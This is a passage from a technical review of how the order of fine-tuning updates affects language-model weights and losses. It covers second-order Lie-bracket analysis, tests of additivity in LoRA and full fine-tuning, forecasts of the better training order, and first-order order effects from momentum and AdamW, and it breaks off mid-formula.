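Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko registered eight properties, a pass threshold for each, and how they would divide the models before they ran the main experiment. They used six models for development and tested Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B only once, after deciding which properties to keep. The registration was partial because they had fixed some details, such as the number of examples per estimate, in their code but not in the dated document.

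Three of the eight measurements correspond to the quantities above, but each uses a different observable. The self-curvature measurement uses the loss as the adapter's weights move along one direction. The joint interaction measurement uses the network's internal activations after adding two fine-tuning changes. The order measurement compares the final weights after one step on each of two tasks.

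### One direction at a time

To measure self-curvature, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko calculated the gradient of the average loss on 32 examples from the five tasks. They then moved the weights a distance σ forward and backward along it. If the loss were exactly linear, the two moves would change it by equal and opposite amounts. Their error measure is the part of the response that fails to cancel, divided by the part that a straight line would produce:

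|L(+σ) + L(−σ) − 2L(0)| / |L(+σ) − L(−σ)|

A loss counted as first-order predictable if this ratio was below 0.10. In the one-weight example the ratio is σ/2 for either loss, so each loss meets this threshold at distances below 0.2.

For all nine models, the median result passed at σ = 0.01, the largest distance in the main experiment, but one run of Pythia-160M passed only up to 0.0001. Eight of the 27 single-seed curves were erratic at the smallest distances, where the loss changes approach the limits of numerical precision.

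In a longer sweep on three models, with one seed each, all 15 combinations of model and task were still linear at 0.01, and 11 had stopped being linear by 0.3. At 0.01, the loss changed between 480 and 4,300 times as much along the gradient as along either of two random directions. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of its starting value in 13 of the 15 combinations. The largest exception was Pythia-410M on BoolQ, where accuracy rose by 10 points.

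*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found a linear range at one scale in one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by adding random noise to its weights. The nine-model study repeated the random perturbations more widely. At the standard noise level, the correlation between the actual change in loss and the change calculated from the gradient ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the models. Effects calculated from a gradient add by construction, as influence scores do, so these correlations make approximate additivity plausible for small random perturbations, at least on the 32 examples used to compute both the gradient and the loss.

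Task updates are not random perturbations, however, and even a single task's gradients change direction quickly. During further training on BoolQ, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tracked the ten directions that captured most of the variation among its gradients. These directions had drifted measurably from their early positions after a median of 16 steps in seven of the models, 32 in GPT-Neo and 80 in DistilGPT-2. A gradient from the base checkpoint can therefore predict the effect of a small step along it but be a poor guide to the direction of training a few dozen steps later.

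### The step size at which order starts to matter

For the order test, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used the three pairs of tasks that can be formed from SST-2, BoolQ and RTE. They took one plain gradient step on each task of a pair, once in each order, with the same batches both times. The *order defect* c is the distance between the two endpoints as a share of the distance that the model moved in the A-then-B run:

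c(η) = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / ‖θ_AB − θ_0‖

The onset η† is the learning rate at which the defect reaches 0.10. At that rate, the two endpoints are separated by 10 per cent of the movement, so at least one of them must be 5 per cent of the movement or more from the additive prediction.

The second-order formula gives the onset without running either sequence. Dividing the length of the order effect by the leading part of the movement, η‖g_A + g_B‖, gives

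c(η) ≈ ηκ, where κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖

and therefore η† ≈ 0.10/κ. In the one-weight example κ is 4, which predicts an onset of 0.025, and the exact value is 0.026. At that learning rate the separate steps have lengths of only 0.026 and 0.053, well inside the distance of 0.2 over which each loss was linear. So even two simple parabolas can combine predictable single steps with a noticeable order effect.

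A full Hessian is far too large to compute. GPT-Neo's adapter has 4.7 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 22 trillion entries. The formula needs only the product of each Hessian with one vector. A program can compute this product by differentiating the gradient along that vector, which takes only a few times as much computation as the gradient itself. As a check, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also estimated curvature from the difference between gradients at two nearby points. They left DistilGPT-2 and OPT-1.3B out of the detailed order measurements because the two estimates disagreed too much for these models. In an earlier, coarser test, both models had exceeded the 10 per cent threshold at the lowest learning rate. Leaving them out may hide two cases of strong order sensitivity, or the same numerical problem may have pushed both models over the threshold in the earlier test.

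The remaining seven models, with two seeds and three task pairs each, gave 42 combinations. The table lists the medians for each model. The last column is the median of the individual products, so it can differ slightly from the product of the two medians.

| Model | κ | Onset η† | η† × κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3,710 | 0.000029 | 0.096 |
| Pythia-410M | 98 | 0.0012 | 0.109 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 19.6 | 0.0054 | 0.102 |
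| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 2.9 | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 9.7 | 0.012 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 0.031 | 0.101 |
| OLMo-7B | 37.1 | 0.0028 | 0.100 |

The individual onsets range from 0.000017 to 0.05, more than three orders of magnitude. Within the Pythia family, the onset occurs at larger steps in larger models, but size alone doesn't explain the differences, since OLMo-7B has a much earlier onset than GPT-Neo-1.3B. In one model with one seed, κ also differed by up to a factor of 15 among the three task pairs, so a learning rate that is safe for one pair may be unsafe for another.

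Learning rates are hard to compare across models whose gradients have different lengths, so Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko converted each onset into the distance the weights had moved, η†‖g_A + g_B‖. This put the order effects on the same scale as the test along a single direction. Of 41 measured onsets, 15 occurred at a distance below 0.01, where the loss along the gradient was still linear. In Pythia-160M the median distance was 0.00088, less than a tenth of the tested linear range. The other 26 onsets occurred above 0.01, where the main experiment had not tested linearity, so they could lie inside or outside the linear range.

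When the gradients of two tasks point in nearly opposite directions, g_A + g_B is short, so κ can be large even if the Lie bracket is modest. The published tables don't separate these causes. Cancellation also makes the net movement shorter than the individual steps, so some of the 15 cases may have involved a step longer than 0.01. The choice of denominator makes a large difference in the one-weight example. With η = 0.1, the order defect is 0.33 because the two steps partly cancel. Dividing the additivity error of 0.02 by the summed lengths of the two steps instead gives 0.07.

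The order defect also doesn't directly measure behaviour. Two endpoints can differ by 10 per cent of the movement, but in directions that hardly affect the model's outputs. There is some evidence that the difference isn't confined to such directions, because in all seven models the Lie bracket pointed toward the most sharply curved directions of the loss far more than a random vector would. But the ten sharpest directions still accounted for only about 1 to 17 per cent of the bracket, depending on the model.

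### How well the formula fits

In Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's first comparison between the formula and the measured onsets, the product η†κ had the right median, but individual models differed by about a factor of ten, and only four of the seven were within a factor of three of the prediction. That comparison used different batches for the two-step runs and the calculation of κ. They then repeated the measurement on a finer grid of learning rates, using the same three batches per task for both.

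The scatter almost disappeared. Across the middle of the range, the measured defect divided by ηκ had a median of 1.002, and 94 per cent of 218 points were within 10 per cent of the formula. The scatter returned to its earlier level when the two-step runs went back to single, separate batches on the same fine grid, so noise from the choice of batch had caused nearly all of it.

A ratio this close to 1 shows that the terms beyond second order are small at these step sizes and that the code computes the curvature correctly. It doesn't show that κ measured on current data can predict the effect of training on future data, and a separate test of such forecasts on fresh data failed. The formula also assumes plain gradient steps. An optimizer that stores averages, such as AdamW, can add an order effect proportional to η, which would be larger than one proportional to η² at small learning rates.

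The pattern also appeared before the 300 steps of preparation. At the original pretrained checkpoints of the seven models, 35 of 38 measurable onsets were within a factor of 1.5 of the formula's predictions, although κ and the onsets typically differed from their values after preparation by a factor of two to three.

In three models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. The median κ was four times as large as with LoRA, and in one case 60 times, so order began to matter at smaller learning rates. The median products η†κ stayed close to the prediction, at 0.090, 0.097 and 0.116. But away from the onset, the measured defect was 1.56 times the predicted one, outside the registered range of 0.9 to 1.1. They suspect rounding error at very small learning rates. They also tried LoRA on two models with 13 and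 14 billion parameters. Six of the 12 combinations agreed closely with the formula, and the other six did not reach a defect of 0.10 at any learning rate tested.

### Adding two task updates in the activations

The measurement closest to the four-model test used longer updates. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained the adapter from the base checkpoint for 40 AdamW steps, separately for each of several tasks, and saved each resulting task vector. They then added the vectors in pairs. This is also the basic operation of task arithmetic, a way of combining fine-tuned models. They multiplied both vectors in a pair by a fraction α between 0.03 and 1 to see how the error depended on their size.

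The observable was a list of numbers, the activations at the last word of a prompt in a layer slightly past the middle of the network, averaged over 16 film reviews from SST-2. Let h(δ) be the shift that a weight change δ causes in this list. The error is

‖h(α(δ_A + δ_B)) − h(αδ_A) − h(αδ_B)‖ / (‖h(αδ_A)‖ + ‖h(αδ_B)‖)

This is the normalized error from the four-model test, but with vector lengths instead of absolute values. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko set the pass threshold at 0.15, well below the 0.5 that two fully redundant updates would produce.

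Every model passed with updates up to about 0.3 of a full task vector. At full size, five of the nine passed, with errors from 0.07 for DistilGPT-2 to 0.14 for Pythia-160M and TinyLlama. The other four failed, with errors of 0.19 for GPT-Neo, 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, and 0.35 for OPT-1.3B. Only one of the three held-out models passed, so the claim that activations add at full size failed the registered test. Raising the threshold to 0.20 would not have changed that result.

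In all nine models, the error grew roughly in proportion to α, as a second-order interaction should when divided by the separate effects. A model with an error of 0.32 at full size would have an error of about 0.1 at α = 0.3. The models differ in how strongly the two updates interact, and none has a threshold at which additivity suddenly fails. Dividing them into passes and failures therefore makes them look more different in kind than they are.

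Because each task vector comes from the same base checkpoint, this experiment measures only the joint interaction. It leaves out how training on B changes when it starts from a model that has already learned A. The two-step experiment includes that change but measures only the difference between the orders, and only in the weights, so neither experiment gives the complete interaction for one update followed by another. The activation test covers only one layer, one kind of prompt and three pairs of tasks, and it did not measure whether the models' answers or accuracy were additive.

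### What LoRA coordinates can hide

LoRA trains two matrices, U and V. The model's outputs depend only on their product, but the optimizer adjusts U and V separately. Doubling U and halving V leaves the outputs unchanged but changes both gradients.

For example, suppose each adapter is the product of two single numbers, u and v. One adapter has u = 1 and v = 1, and another has u = 2 and v = 0.5, so both products equal 1. If the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the product grows, the gradient for u is v and the gradient for v is u. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the first adapter to u = 0.9 and v = 0.9, whose product is 0.81. The same step moves the second to u = 1.95 and v = 0.3, whose product is 0.585. The second product changed more than twice as much, even though the two models gave identical outputs before the step and received the same data at the same learning rate.

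Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested the same kind of rescaling on trained networks. The query and key matrices in an attention layer have a similar redundancy, because the attention scores depend only on their product. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling these matrices left every predicted label unchanged but enlarged the first-order change that a gradient step would make to their product by a factor of 10 to 23. Kim also rewrote six trained LoRA adapters without altering their outputs, but rankings and other decisions based on their gradients could still change.

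The values of κ, the onsets and the linear range of 0.01 all depend on how training happened to divide the adapter between U and V. Two adapters with identical outputs can have different onsets. Anyone who trains those particular matrices with plain gradient steps will still see the order effect, but its size depends on more than the function the model has learned. Distances between endpoints also depend on how the adapter is divided. The points (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) represent the same function but are 1.1 apart, so two orders of training could end at different weights and still produce the same behavior. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko acknowledge this and have not repeated the order measurements with rescaled matrices. Full fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem entirely, since it trains the query and key matrices too.

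The activation test did include a control. Adding two task vectors in LoRA coordinates means adding the changes to U and the changes to V separately. When the network multiplies the two sums, adapter A's change to U is multiplied by adapter B's change to V, and the reverse, which creates terms that neither adapter contained. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a proof that the result of summing the matrices separately depends on the arbitrary way each product is split into two matrices, whereas the sum of the products does not. The two methods agree when all the adapters share one frozen matrix.

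Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko therefore multiplied each task's LoRA factors to get its weight change, then added the weight changes. The median error at full scale fell from 0.180 to 0.131. Of the five models whose error reached the 0.15 threshold in this rerun, only TinyLlama dropped below it. Adding the LoRA factors directly had inflated the errors, but in the other four models the network's nonlinear response to the combined weight change was enough to cause the failure.

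## Predicting the effect of swapping two updates

The length of the Lie bracket shows how far apart two orders of training will end. A developer with two datasets usually cares more about which order will leave the model better at some third task, and the bracket's direction can be used to predict this before training in either order. Sweeney found that such predictions were usually right for short runs of plain gradient steps, but Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko could not validate them on fresh data.

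### From the bracket to a forecast

Let L_E be the loss on the target task. For one gradient step on each of A and B, Sweeney forecasts the better order as follows:

1. Compute the gradients g_A and g_B at the base checkpoint θ_0.
2. Compute the Hessian-vector products H_B g_A and H_A g_B, and subtract the second from the first to get the bracket b.
3. Compute the target gradient g_E at the point θ_ref = θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B), which is the additive prediction for the weights.
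4. Project the bracket on the target gradient: σ = g_E · b.
5. Train on A first if σ is negative, and on B first if it is positive.

The rule rests on the approximation L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η²σ. The size of η²σ also estimates how much the choice of order matters.

The one-weight example with minima at 1 and −1 shows why the third step uses the additive prediction instead of the base checkpoint. Suppose η = 0.1 and the target loss is θ². The bracket is −4, and the additive prediction is θ = −0.1, where the gradient of θ² is −0.2. This gives σ = 0.8 and a forecast difference of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which matches the order effect calculated earlier. The positive sign means that B should come first. At the base checkpoint, θ = 0, the target loss is flat, so using the gradient there would give σ = 0 and no forecast.

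The procedure requires three gradients and two Hessian-vector products, and each Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as two gradients. Trying both orders with k steps per dataset requires 4k gradients. On Llama-3.2-1B, a forecast took 0.8 seconds, while running both orders for 20 steps per dataset took 10.8 seconds.

### Accuracy in short runs

Sweeney tested the forecasts with plain gradient steps on two matrices in the last layer of each language model, about 1 to 2 per cent of the weights. Each trial used two source datasets and a target, and a forecast counted as correct if it picked the order with the lower loss on held-out target examples. The sources were task categories from the Dolly instruction set, groups of preference pairs from UltraFeedback, or 17 kinds of text from the Pile. For the Pile tests, a simpler baseline was to train last on the source whose gradient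 was closest in direction to the target's.

| Training | Model | Trials | Bracket correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 480 | 98.1% | – |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 356 | 98.9% | – |
| Pretraining text | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,020 | 87.7% | 61.8% |
| Pretraining text | Llama-3.2-1B | 1,020 | 92.0% | 77.9% |
| Pretraining text | SmolLM3-3B | 1,020 | 87.2% | 61.3% |
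| Pretraining text | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,020 | 82.4% | 67.2% |

These figures are for one step on each source. To test longer runs, Sweeney kept the forecast from the base checkpoint and trained for more steps. On Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 94.3 per cent at five steps per source, 81.5 per cent at 20 and 65.3 per cent at 50. By 20 steps, it had fallen to 73.1 per cent in instruction tuning and 72.2 per cent in preference optimization. Fine-tuning stages often last for hundreds or thousands of steps, so the forecast loses most of its advantage over chance well before the end of a typical stage. With AdamW, accuracy stayed between 47 and 57 per cent at every length from 5 to 50 steps, because the bracket leaves out the order effects from the optimizer's stored averages.

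Smaller steps sometimes made the predictions less accurate, even though the formula becomes more exact as η shrinks. Accuracy fell from 84 per cent at η = 0.003 to 56 per cent at 0.0003 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 82 to 62 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The order effect shrinks with η², so at small steps rounding error can hide it. That would explain why predictions were still 93 per cent accurate at 0.0003 for Llama-3.2-1B, the only one of the four models that Sweeney ran entirely in 32-bit precision. Sweeney chose a step size for each model from about 40 pilot trials, and the accuracies in the table depend on that choice.

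A correct prediction may be of little use when swapping the updates barely changes the loss. On Llama-3.2-1B at η = 0.001, for example, the two orders differed by an average of 0.0003 nats in target loss.

Pairwise forecasts can also rank longer schedules. With three sources, adding up the pairwise scores identified the best of the six possible orders in 87.5 per cent of 200 trials. With 56 subjects from the MMLU knowledge benchmark and one step on each, a ranking by summed scores beat at least 99 per cent of 500 random orders. Sweeney compared it with sorting the subjects by gradient length, longest first, which did worse than 99 per cent of the random orders. But reversing a schedule reverses the sign of every pairwise bracket effect, so sorting from shortest to longest should have beaten nearly all of the random orders. The MMLU result is therefore weak evidence that the bracket improves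 on gradient length. A test with 85 programming languages and Python as the target gives stronger evidence. The bracket ranking reached the 99th percentile and the longest-first sort reached the 69th, which would put the shortest-first sort near the 31st.

### The bilingual pretraining test

Rukhovich and colleagues had earlier compared the same kind of forecast with the effect of a much longer intervention. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on an equal mixture of English and Russian text. They then trained from each of four checkpoints for 4,000 steps with extra text in one language and 4,000 steps with extra text in the other, and repeated this in the opposite order. Both schedules contained the same total amount of each language as an unmodified run. They averaged the gradients and Hessian-vector products over 100 batches each to reduce noise.

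The forecast direction was correct at three of the four checkpoints, but the forecast size was unreliable. Between the checkpoints at 2,000 and 14,000 steps, the forecast effect on the English loss fell by a factor of 14, while the measured effect of one of the schedules only halved.

A much simpler rule, that the more recent language benefits, would have done better without any calculation of curvature. The model generally had a lower loss on the language it had seen more of at the end, and the measured effects had the same signs at all four checkpoints, so the rule would have been right every time.

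Rukhovich and colleagues give several possible reasons for the mismatch. They trained with Adam, while the theory assumes plain gradient steps. The gradients were noisy, and 8,000 steps is a long way to extrapolate from one point when the longest run had only 28,000. They present the projection as a way to check whether an existing schedule could be improved at a given point, not as an algorithm for building a good one.

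### A forecast from separate data

A developer would normally estimate the bracket from a sample of each dataset, train on other batches and then evaluate the model on new examples. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko designed a test that also used separate examples for each stage. For each of five tasks, they used 60 examples to calculate the bracket and the target gradients, a different 60 to take the two steps, and 128 more to measure the effect on the loss. They registered the criteria in advance and ran the test on GPT-2-large, OLMo-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with three seeds and all ten pairs of tasks, for 120 combinations.

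They used the estimated bracket to set each step size so that the two endpoints should differ by about 5 per cent of the distance moved. For 73 of the 120 combinations, that step size fell outside the allowed range of 0.00001 to 0.03. They had decided beforehand that the overall test would be invalid if this happened for more than a quarter of the combinations, so the result doesn't cleanly refute the forecast. The remaining 47 combinations didn't support the forecast either.

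In those combinations, the bracket from one sample barely resembled the difference between the endpoints from another. The median cosine between them was 0.043, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The registered criterion required more than 0.5. When both came from the same sample, the median cosine was 0.9987. Matching each bracket with the wrong pair of tasks lowered the cross-sample cosine to 0.004, so the bracket carried some, but very little, information about its own pair across samples.

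The forecasts of the loss were also poor. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko scored them with a version of R² that equals 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting no effect. The score was −560, so the squared errors were 561 times as large as those from predicting no effect. The score was still −21 when the bracket and the steps used the same sample.

### Whether the results conflict

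The two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies scored different things. Sweeney counted correct signs, while Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's registered criteria concerned the direction of the weight difference and the size of the effect on the loss. A very negative R² doesn't rule out accurate signs. For example, if every true effect were 1 or −1, and every forecast had the right sign but was 24 times too large, the forecasts would always pick the better order, yet R² would be −528.

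The cosine of 0.043 is harder to reconcile with reliable forecasts, and data reuse is probably the main reason for the discrepancy. Sweeney measured the target loss on held-out examples but used the same training batches for both orders. In pilot trials for preference optimization, the bracket and the measured weight difference had an average cosine of 0.999. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko obtained almost the same value with shared data, but it fell to nearly zero with separate data. This suggests that Sweeney calculated the bracket from the training batches, and that the near-perfect accuracy after one step depends on doing so.

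The studies also differed in step size, which Sweeney tuned for accurate signs and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko set by a fixed rule. Sweeney took the target gradient at the additive prediction and trained ordinary weights in the last layer, whereas Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took the gradient at the base checkpoint and trained LoRA matrices in the attention layers. Finding out which difference matters would require repeating Sweeney's sign test with separate batches for the bracket and the updates.

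Sweeney's later paper, *Commutator Memory* (2026), supports the explanation based on data reuse. It describes its results as "measurements, not deployment tools" because the bracket is tied to particular batches, optimizer states and step sizes. In an experiment modelled on reinforcement learning, a bracket from one set of sampled responses did not transfer to updates that used another set. A developer who fixes the batches in advance can still calculate their bracket before training, but this takes a lot of compute for a long stage with many batches, and the calculation covers only the first steps.

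A coarser summary of the bracket seems to stay similar when the data changes. Sweeney scored each token in the vocabulary by calculating how the bracket's weight change would alter the token's logit, multiplying by the model's error on that token, and averaging over the target text. The scores add up to η²σ, so they divide the forecast among the tokens. On three models, brackets from separate batches shared 93 to 97 per cent of their 20 highest-scoring tokens, while random directions shared 35 to 49 per cent of theirs with the bracket. For code and legal text, nine of the top 20 were digits. A sample may therefore be enough to predict which tokens are most affected by order, even if it can't predict the exact direction in the weights.

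### Reading the order from the weights

Two models trained on the same batches in opposite orders differ by about η²b. Sweeney used this to tell which model had followed which order, given the base model, the two data sources and both final models. The test projects the difference between the final models onto the bracket b, and the sign of the result gives the order. After one plain gradient step on each source, the test was right in 66 of 72 cases across four base models. It was right in all 18 cases for each of the 4 and 8 billion parameter models, 16 of 18 at 1.5 billion and 14 of 18 at 1 billion.

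With only one of the two final models, the test did no better than chance on three of the four base models and reached 78 per cent on Qwen-3-4B. The reason bears directly on additivity. To second order, the two endpoints are

θ_AB ≈ θ_ref + η²(c + b/2) and θ_BA ≈ θ_ref + η²(c − b/2)

where c = (H_B g_A + H_A g_B)/2. Both orders miss the additive prediction θ_ref by the same amount η²c, and the bracket then separates them. If c has a large component along b, both endpoints lie on the same side of θ_ref, and one model alone doesn't reveal the order. In the one-weight example where both losses have their minimum at 1, the bracket is zero and the shared term is the whole error.

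The shared term affects losses as well as weights. In the earlier study, Sweeney shifted the additive prediction by half the bracket, in the direction that should lower the target loss, and left out the shared term. On Llama-3.2-1B, the resulting weights had a lower loss than both orders in 95 of 204 trials. If the forecast sign is right, these weights differ from those of the better order only by the shared term, so that term seems to have helped about as often as it harmed. A developer who knows which order is better still doesn't know whether its loss will be above or below that of the additive prediction.

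### Editing the difference

Sweeney also tried to remove order effects by changing the training or the model's weights. In Qwen-3-4B, Sweeney took the ten tokens that contributed most to the gap in loss between the two orders and reduced their weight in the training loss by 90 per cent. Over 90 trials, this closed a median of 32 per cent of the gap, compared with 0.2 per cent for equally frequent tokens that contributed almost nothing to it. The gap shrank in only 76 per cent of the trials. A smaller gap also doesn't mean that either order gives a lower loss.

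A more direct edit subtracts η²b from the model that trained on A first, which should turn it into the model that trained on B first. In preference optimization on Qwen-3-4B, with the bracket computed from the same batches, this closed a median of 77 per cent of the gap between the two models. As the formula predicts, subtracting half as much closed about half of the gap, and subtracting twice as much left it about as large as before. Random changes of the same length had almost no effect. In ordinary fine-tuning on text, the results of the same edit ranged from closing 80 per cent of the gap for mathematics and legal text to widening it by 51 per cent for code and biomedical text. The edit failed mainly where the original gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 nats.

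When Sweeney applied separate parts of the bracket to Qwen-3-4B as small edits, the changes in loss were also nearly additive, with a mean relative error of 4.3 per cent. Like adding task vectors, this tests only how fixed weight changes interact when combined, and a nearly linear response is unsurprising for such small edits.

### How the trace fades

The weight difference between two training orders changes with further training. Sweeney took pairs of Qwen-3-4B models that had trained in opposite orders and trained both models in each pair on the same further batches from a third kind of text. This is a twin-run experiment in which the perturbation is a swap of two updates. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the weight difference initially pointed along the bracket.

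Among those 18, the median share of the original projection on the bracket was 27 per cent after four further updates, 14 per cent after eight and 7 per cent after 16. The share roughly halved each time the number of updates doubled. If each update had removed a fixed fraction, as in the textbook quadratic case, the rate of decline between the fourth and eighth updates would have left about 4 per cent after 16. Three medians from 18 runs are only tentative evidence that the projection shrinks more slowly as training continues. Runs also varied, and after 16 updates the projection was positive in only 13 of all 20.

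The projection measures only the part of the difference between the two models that still points along the original bracket. Further training can turn the difference toward other directions or enlarge it there, so a shrinking projection doesn't mean the models have become the same or their behaviour has converged.

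## How the optimizer's memory weights each update by its position

Sweeney's forecasts of the better training order failed with AdamW because the Lie bracket describes an optimizer that uses each gradient once and then discards it. Momentum and AdamW apply each gradient over many steps. In a short run, an early update therefore moves the weights further by the end than an equally large late update, and swapping the two changes the result in proportion to the learning rate η. With plain gradient steps, the change is proportional to η², so when η is small, the optimizer's memory can cause most of the order effect.

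### What the optimizer stores

Momentum keeps a running average m of the gradients and moves the weights along it:

m_t = βm_(t−1) + (1 − β)g_t

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − ηm_t

With the common setting β = 0.9, each step keeps 90 per cent of the old average and adds 10 per cent of the new gradient. AdamW also keeps an average v of the squared gradients, separately for each weight, and divides by its square root. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives the update as

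θ_t = (1 − ηλ)θ_(t−1) − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

where λ sets the weight decay and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, which depends on the number of steps so far. The division gives weights with small gradients steps of about the same size as weights with large ones.

Gradients fade from the first average much faster than from the second. Guo (2026) calculates in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* that, with the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, a gradient's share falls to 37 per cent of its initial value after about 9.5 steps in the first average and 999.5 in the second.

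The step count is also part of the optimizer's state, because AdamW's bias correction depends on it. When the method in *Task Vector Descent* (2026) accepts only part of a round of training, it moves the averages and the step count by the same fraction as the weights.

Guo tested how much the averages matter for predicting a response. Guo slightly changed the balance between two losses during an eight-step training run of a small image network on simulated magnets. Calculating the effect by differentiating through all eight steps gave a normalized error of about 0.002. When Guo left out the part of the effect that passes through the stored averages, the error rose to 0.69.

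### The weight of each position

Suppose a run has K steps and the learning rate is so small that the gradients stay almost the same as at the base checkpoint. The gradient at position r enters the average with a factor of 1 − β, and at a later step t the average still contains (1 − β)β^(t−r) of it. The optimizer applies the average at every step from r to K, so by the end it has applied the gradient with a total weight of

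(1 − β)(1 + β + … + β^(K−r)) = 1 − β^(K−r+1)

The endpoint is θ_0 minus η times the weighted sum of the gradients, plus a term from the average stored at the start. That term is the same for every order of the updates.

For two steps with β = 0.9, the first gradient has a weight of 0.19 and the second 0.10. Swapping A and B therefore changes the endpoint by

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ 0.09η(g_B − g_A)

With plain gradient steps, both weights are 1, so this difference is zero and only the bracket remains. The one-weight example with minima at 1 and −1 shows the contrast with momentum. The momentum runs start with the average at zero.

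| Order effect, θ_AB − θ_BA | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.0266 | 0.0524 |

With momentum, doubling the learning rate only roughly doubles the order effect. At η = 0.1, the formula gives 0.09 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.027, and curvature accounts for the remaining −0.0004. The two effects have opposite signs, so the bracket alone would give the wrong sign for the order effect in the momentum runs.

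Momentum with constant gradients is still linear, so the weights' responses to separate gradients add. Each gradient's contribution depends on how many steps the optimizer has had to apply it, but not on the other gradients. The weights' response to a single gradient (the impulse response) grows from 0.10 to 0.19 to 0.271 over the first three steps and eventually approaches 1.

The four-model test can still make A and B seem to interact if the single-update runs take only one step. In the example with η = 0.1, one step on A alone moves θ to 0.01 and one step on B alone moves it to −0.02, which predicts −0.01 for both. Training on A and then B actually gives −0.0012, because the optimizer keeps applying A's gradient during B's step. Giving every run two steps, with each update in its original position, corrects for this. The A-only run then takes a zero-gradient step after A and ends at 0.019,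 while the B-only run takes one before B and ends at −0.02. The prediction becomes −0.001, and its error falls from 0.0088 to 0.0002.

### Where AdamW stops being linear

If the stored average is fixed, a momentum update is a constant plus a multiple of the new gradient. *OptiSelect* (2026), a study of how optimizers affect data selection, points out that AdamW's denominator also depends on the new gradient. The effect is clearest at the first step, when both averages start at zero and the corrections make m̂ equal to the gradient g and v̂ equal to g². The ratio m̂/√v̂ is then 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. Gradients of 1, 2 and 3 would all move the weight by the same distance η, whereas linearity would require the gradient of 3 to move it as far as the other two combined.

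After many steps, a single gradient usually changes the denominator very little, so AdamW behaves more like momentum. But the remaining difference between them can matter a great deal when researchers divide a result among training examples. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.11 between the examples' true contributions under Adam and those calculated as if for plain gradient steps. Their own method makes the contributions add again by assuming that the optimizer's state stays fixed.

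### Order effects proportional to the learning rate

In June 2026, in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney proved a general version of the result for momentum. If an optimizer's memory fades at a fixed rate per step, however small the learning rate, then reordering the same updates has an effect proportional to η unless the leading terms happen to cancel. For AdamW with a fixed denominator, the weight of position r is

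W_r = (1 − β) Σ_t β^(t−r) / (1 − β^(s+t)), summed from t = r to K

where s is the number of steps taken before the run began. With s = 100 this is almost the same as the weight for momentum. Over 16 steps, it falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last.

Sweeney tested this by training LoRA adapters on Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B for 16 steps, using two kinds of text in either order, and fitting the order effect to a power of η. The exponents were 0.91 and 0.92 with AdamW and 2.01 and 1.96 with plain gradient steps. In a separate test on Pythia-1B, adding momentum to plain steps changed the exponent from 1.99 to 1.00, so the exponent can drop to about 1 without AdamW's division.

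Comparisons between learning rates can be misleading because the preparatory training may end in a different state at each rate. To avoid this, Sweeney prepared one Pythia-1B adapter on mathematics and code, saved its complete state, and replayed the same set of 16-step orderings from that state at every learning rate η. The replay was bit-for-bit deterministic. The variance among the orderings grew as η to the power 1.83 with AdamW, 2.00 with momentum and 4.00 with plain gradient steps. Variance is a squared quantity, so powers of 2 and 4 correspond to effects proportional to η and η².

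As a control in other runs, Sweeney tied the memory to the learning rate by setting β = e^(−aη) with a constant a, so that halving η doubles the number of steps over which the average decays. This *matched clock* brought the exponent of the order effect back to 1.97 on both models. In a wider sweep of learning rates, the variance exponent was 3.94 with the matched clock, 3.83 with plain steps and 1.20 with AdamW. The AdamW figure is low because its preparatory training ended in different states. Correcting for the measured difference raises it to 1.86.

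The control confirms that the fixed memory length causes the first-order effect, but it doesn't make positions count equally. At η = 0.00005, Sweeney's settings give the first of 16 gradients a weight of 0.041 and the last 0.003. The absolute differences are small because the optimizer has so far applied little of any gradient.

Even with plain gradient steps, the order of updates can have a first-order effect if the learning rate changes during training, since an update counts for more when the rate is higher. The exponents above apply to runs with a constant learning rate.

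### Shuffle noise and the seed budget

Shuffling the training data assigns each batch to a random position, so unequal weights turn the shuffle into noise. Let φ_i be the first-order effect of batch i on the observable, per unit of weight and learning rate, and let σ_φ² be the variance of these values. If W̄ is the average weight, Sweeney's formula for the variance between shuffles is

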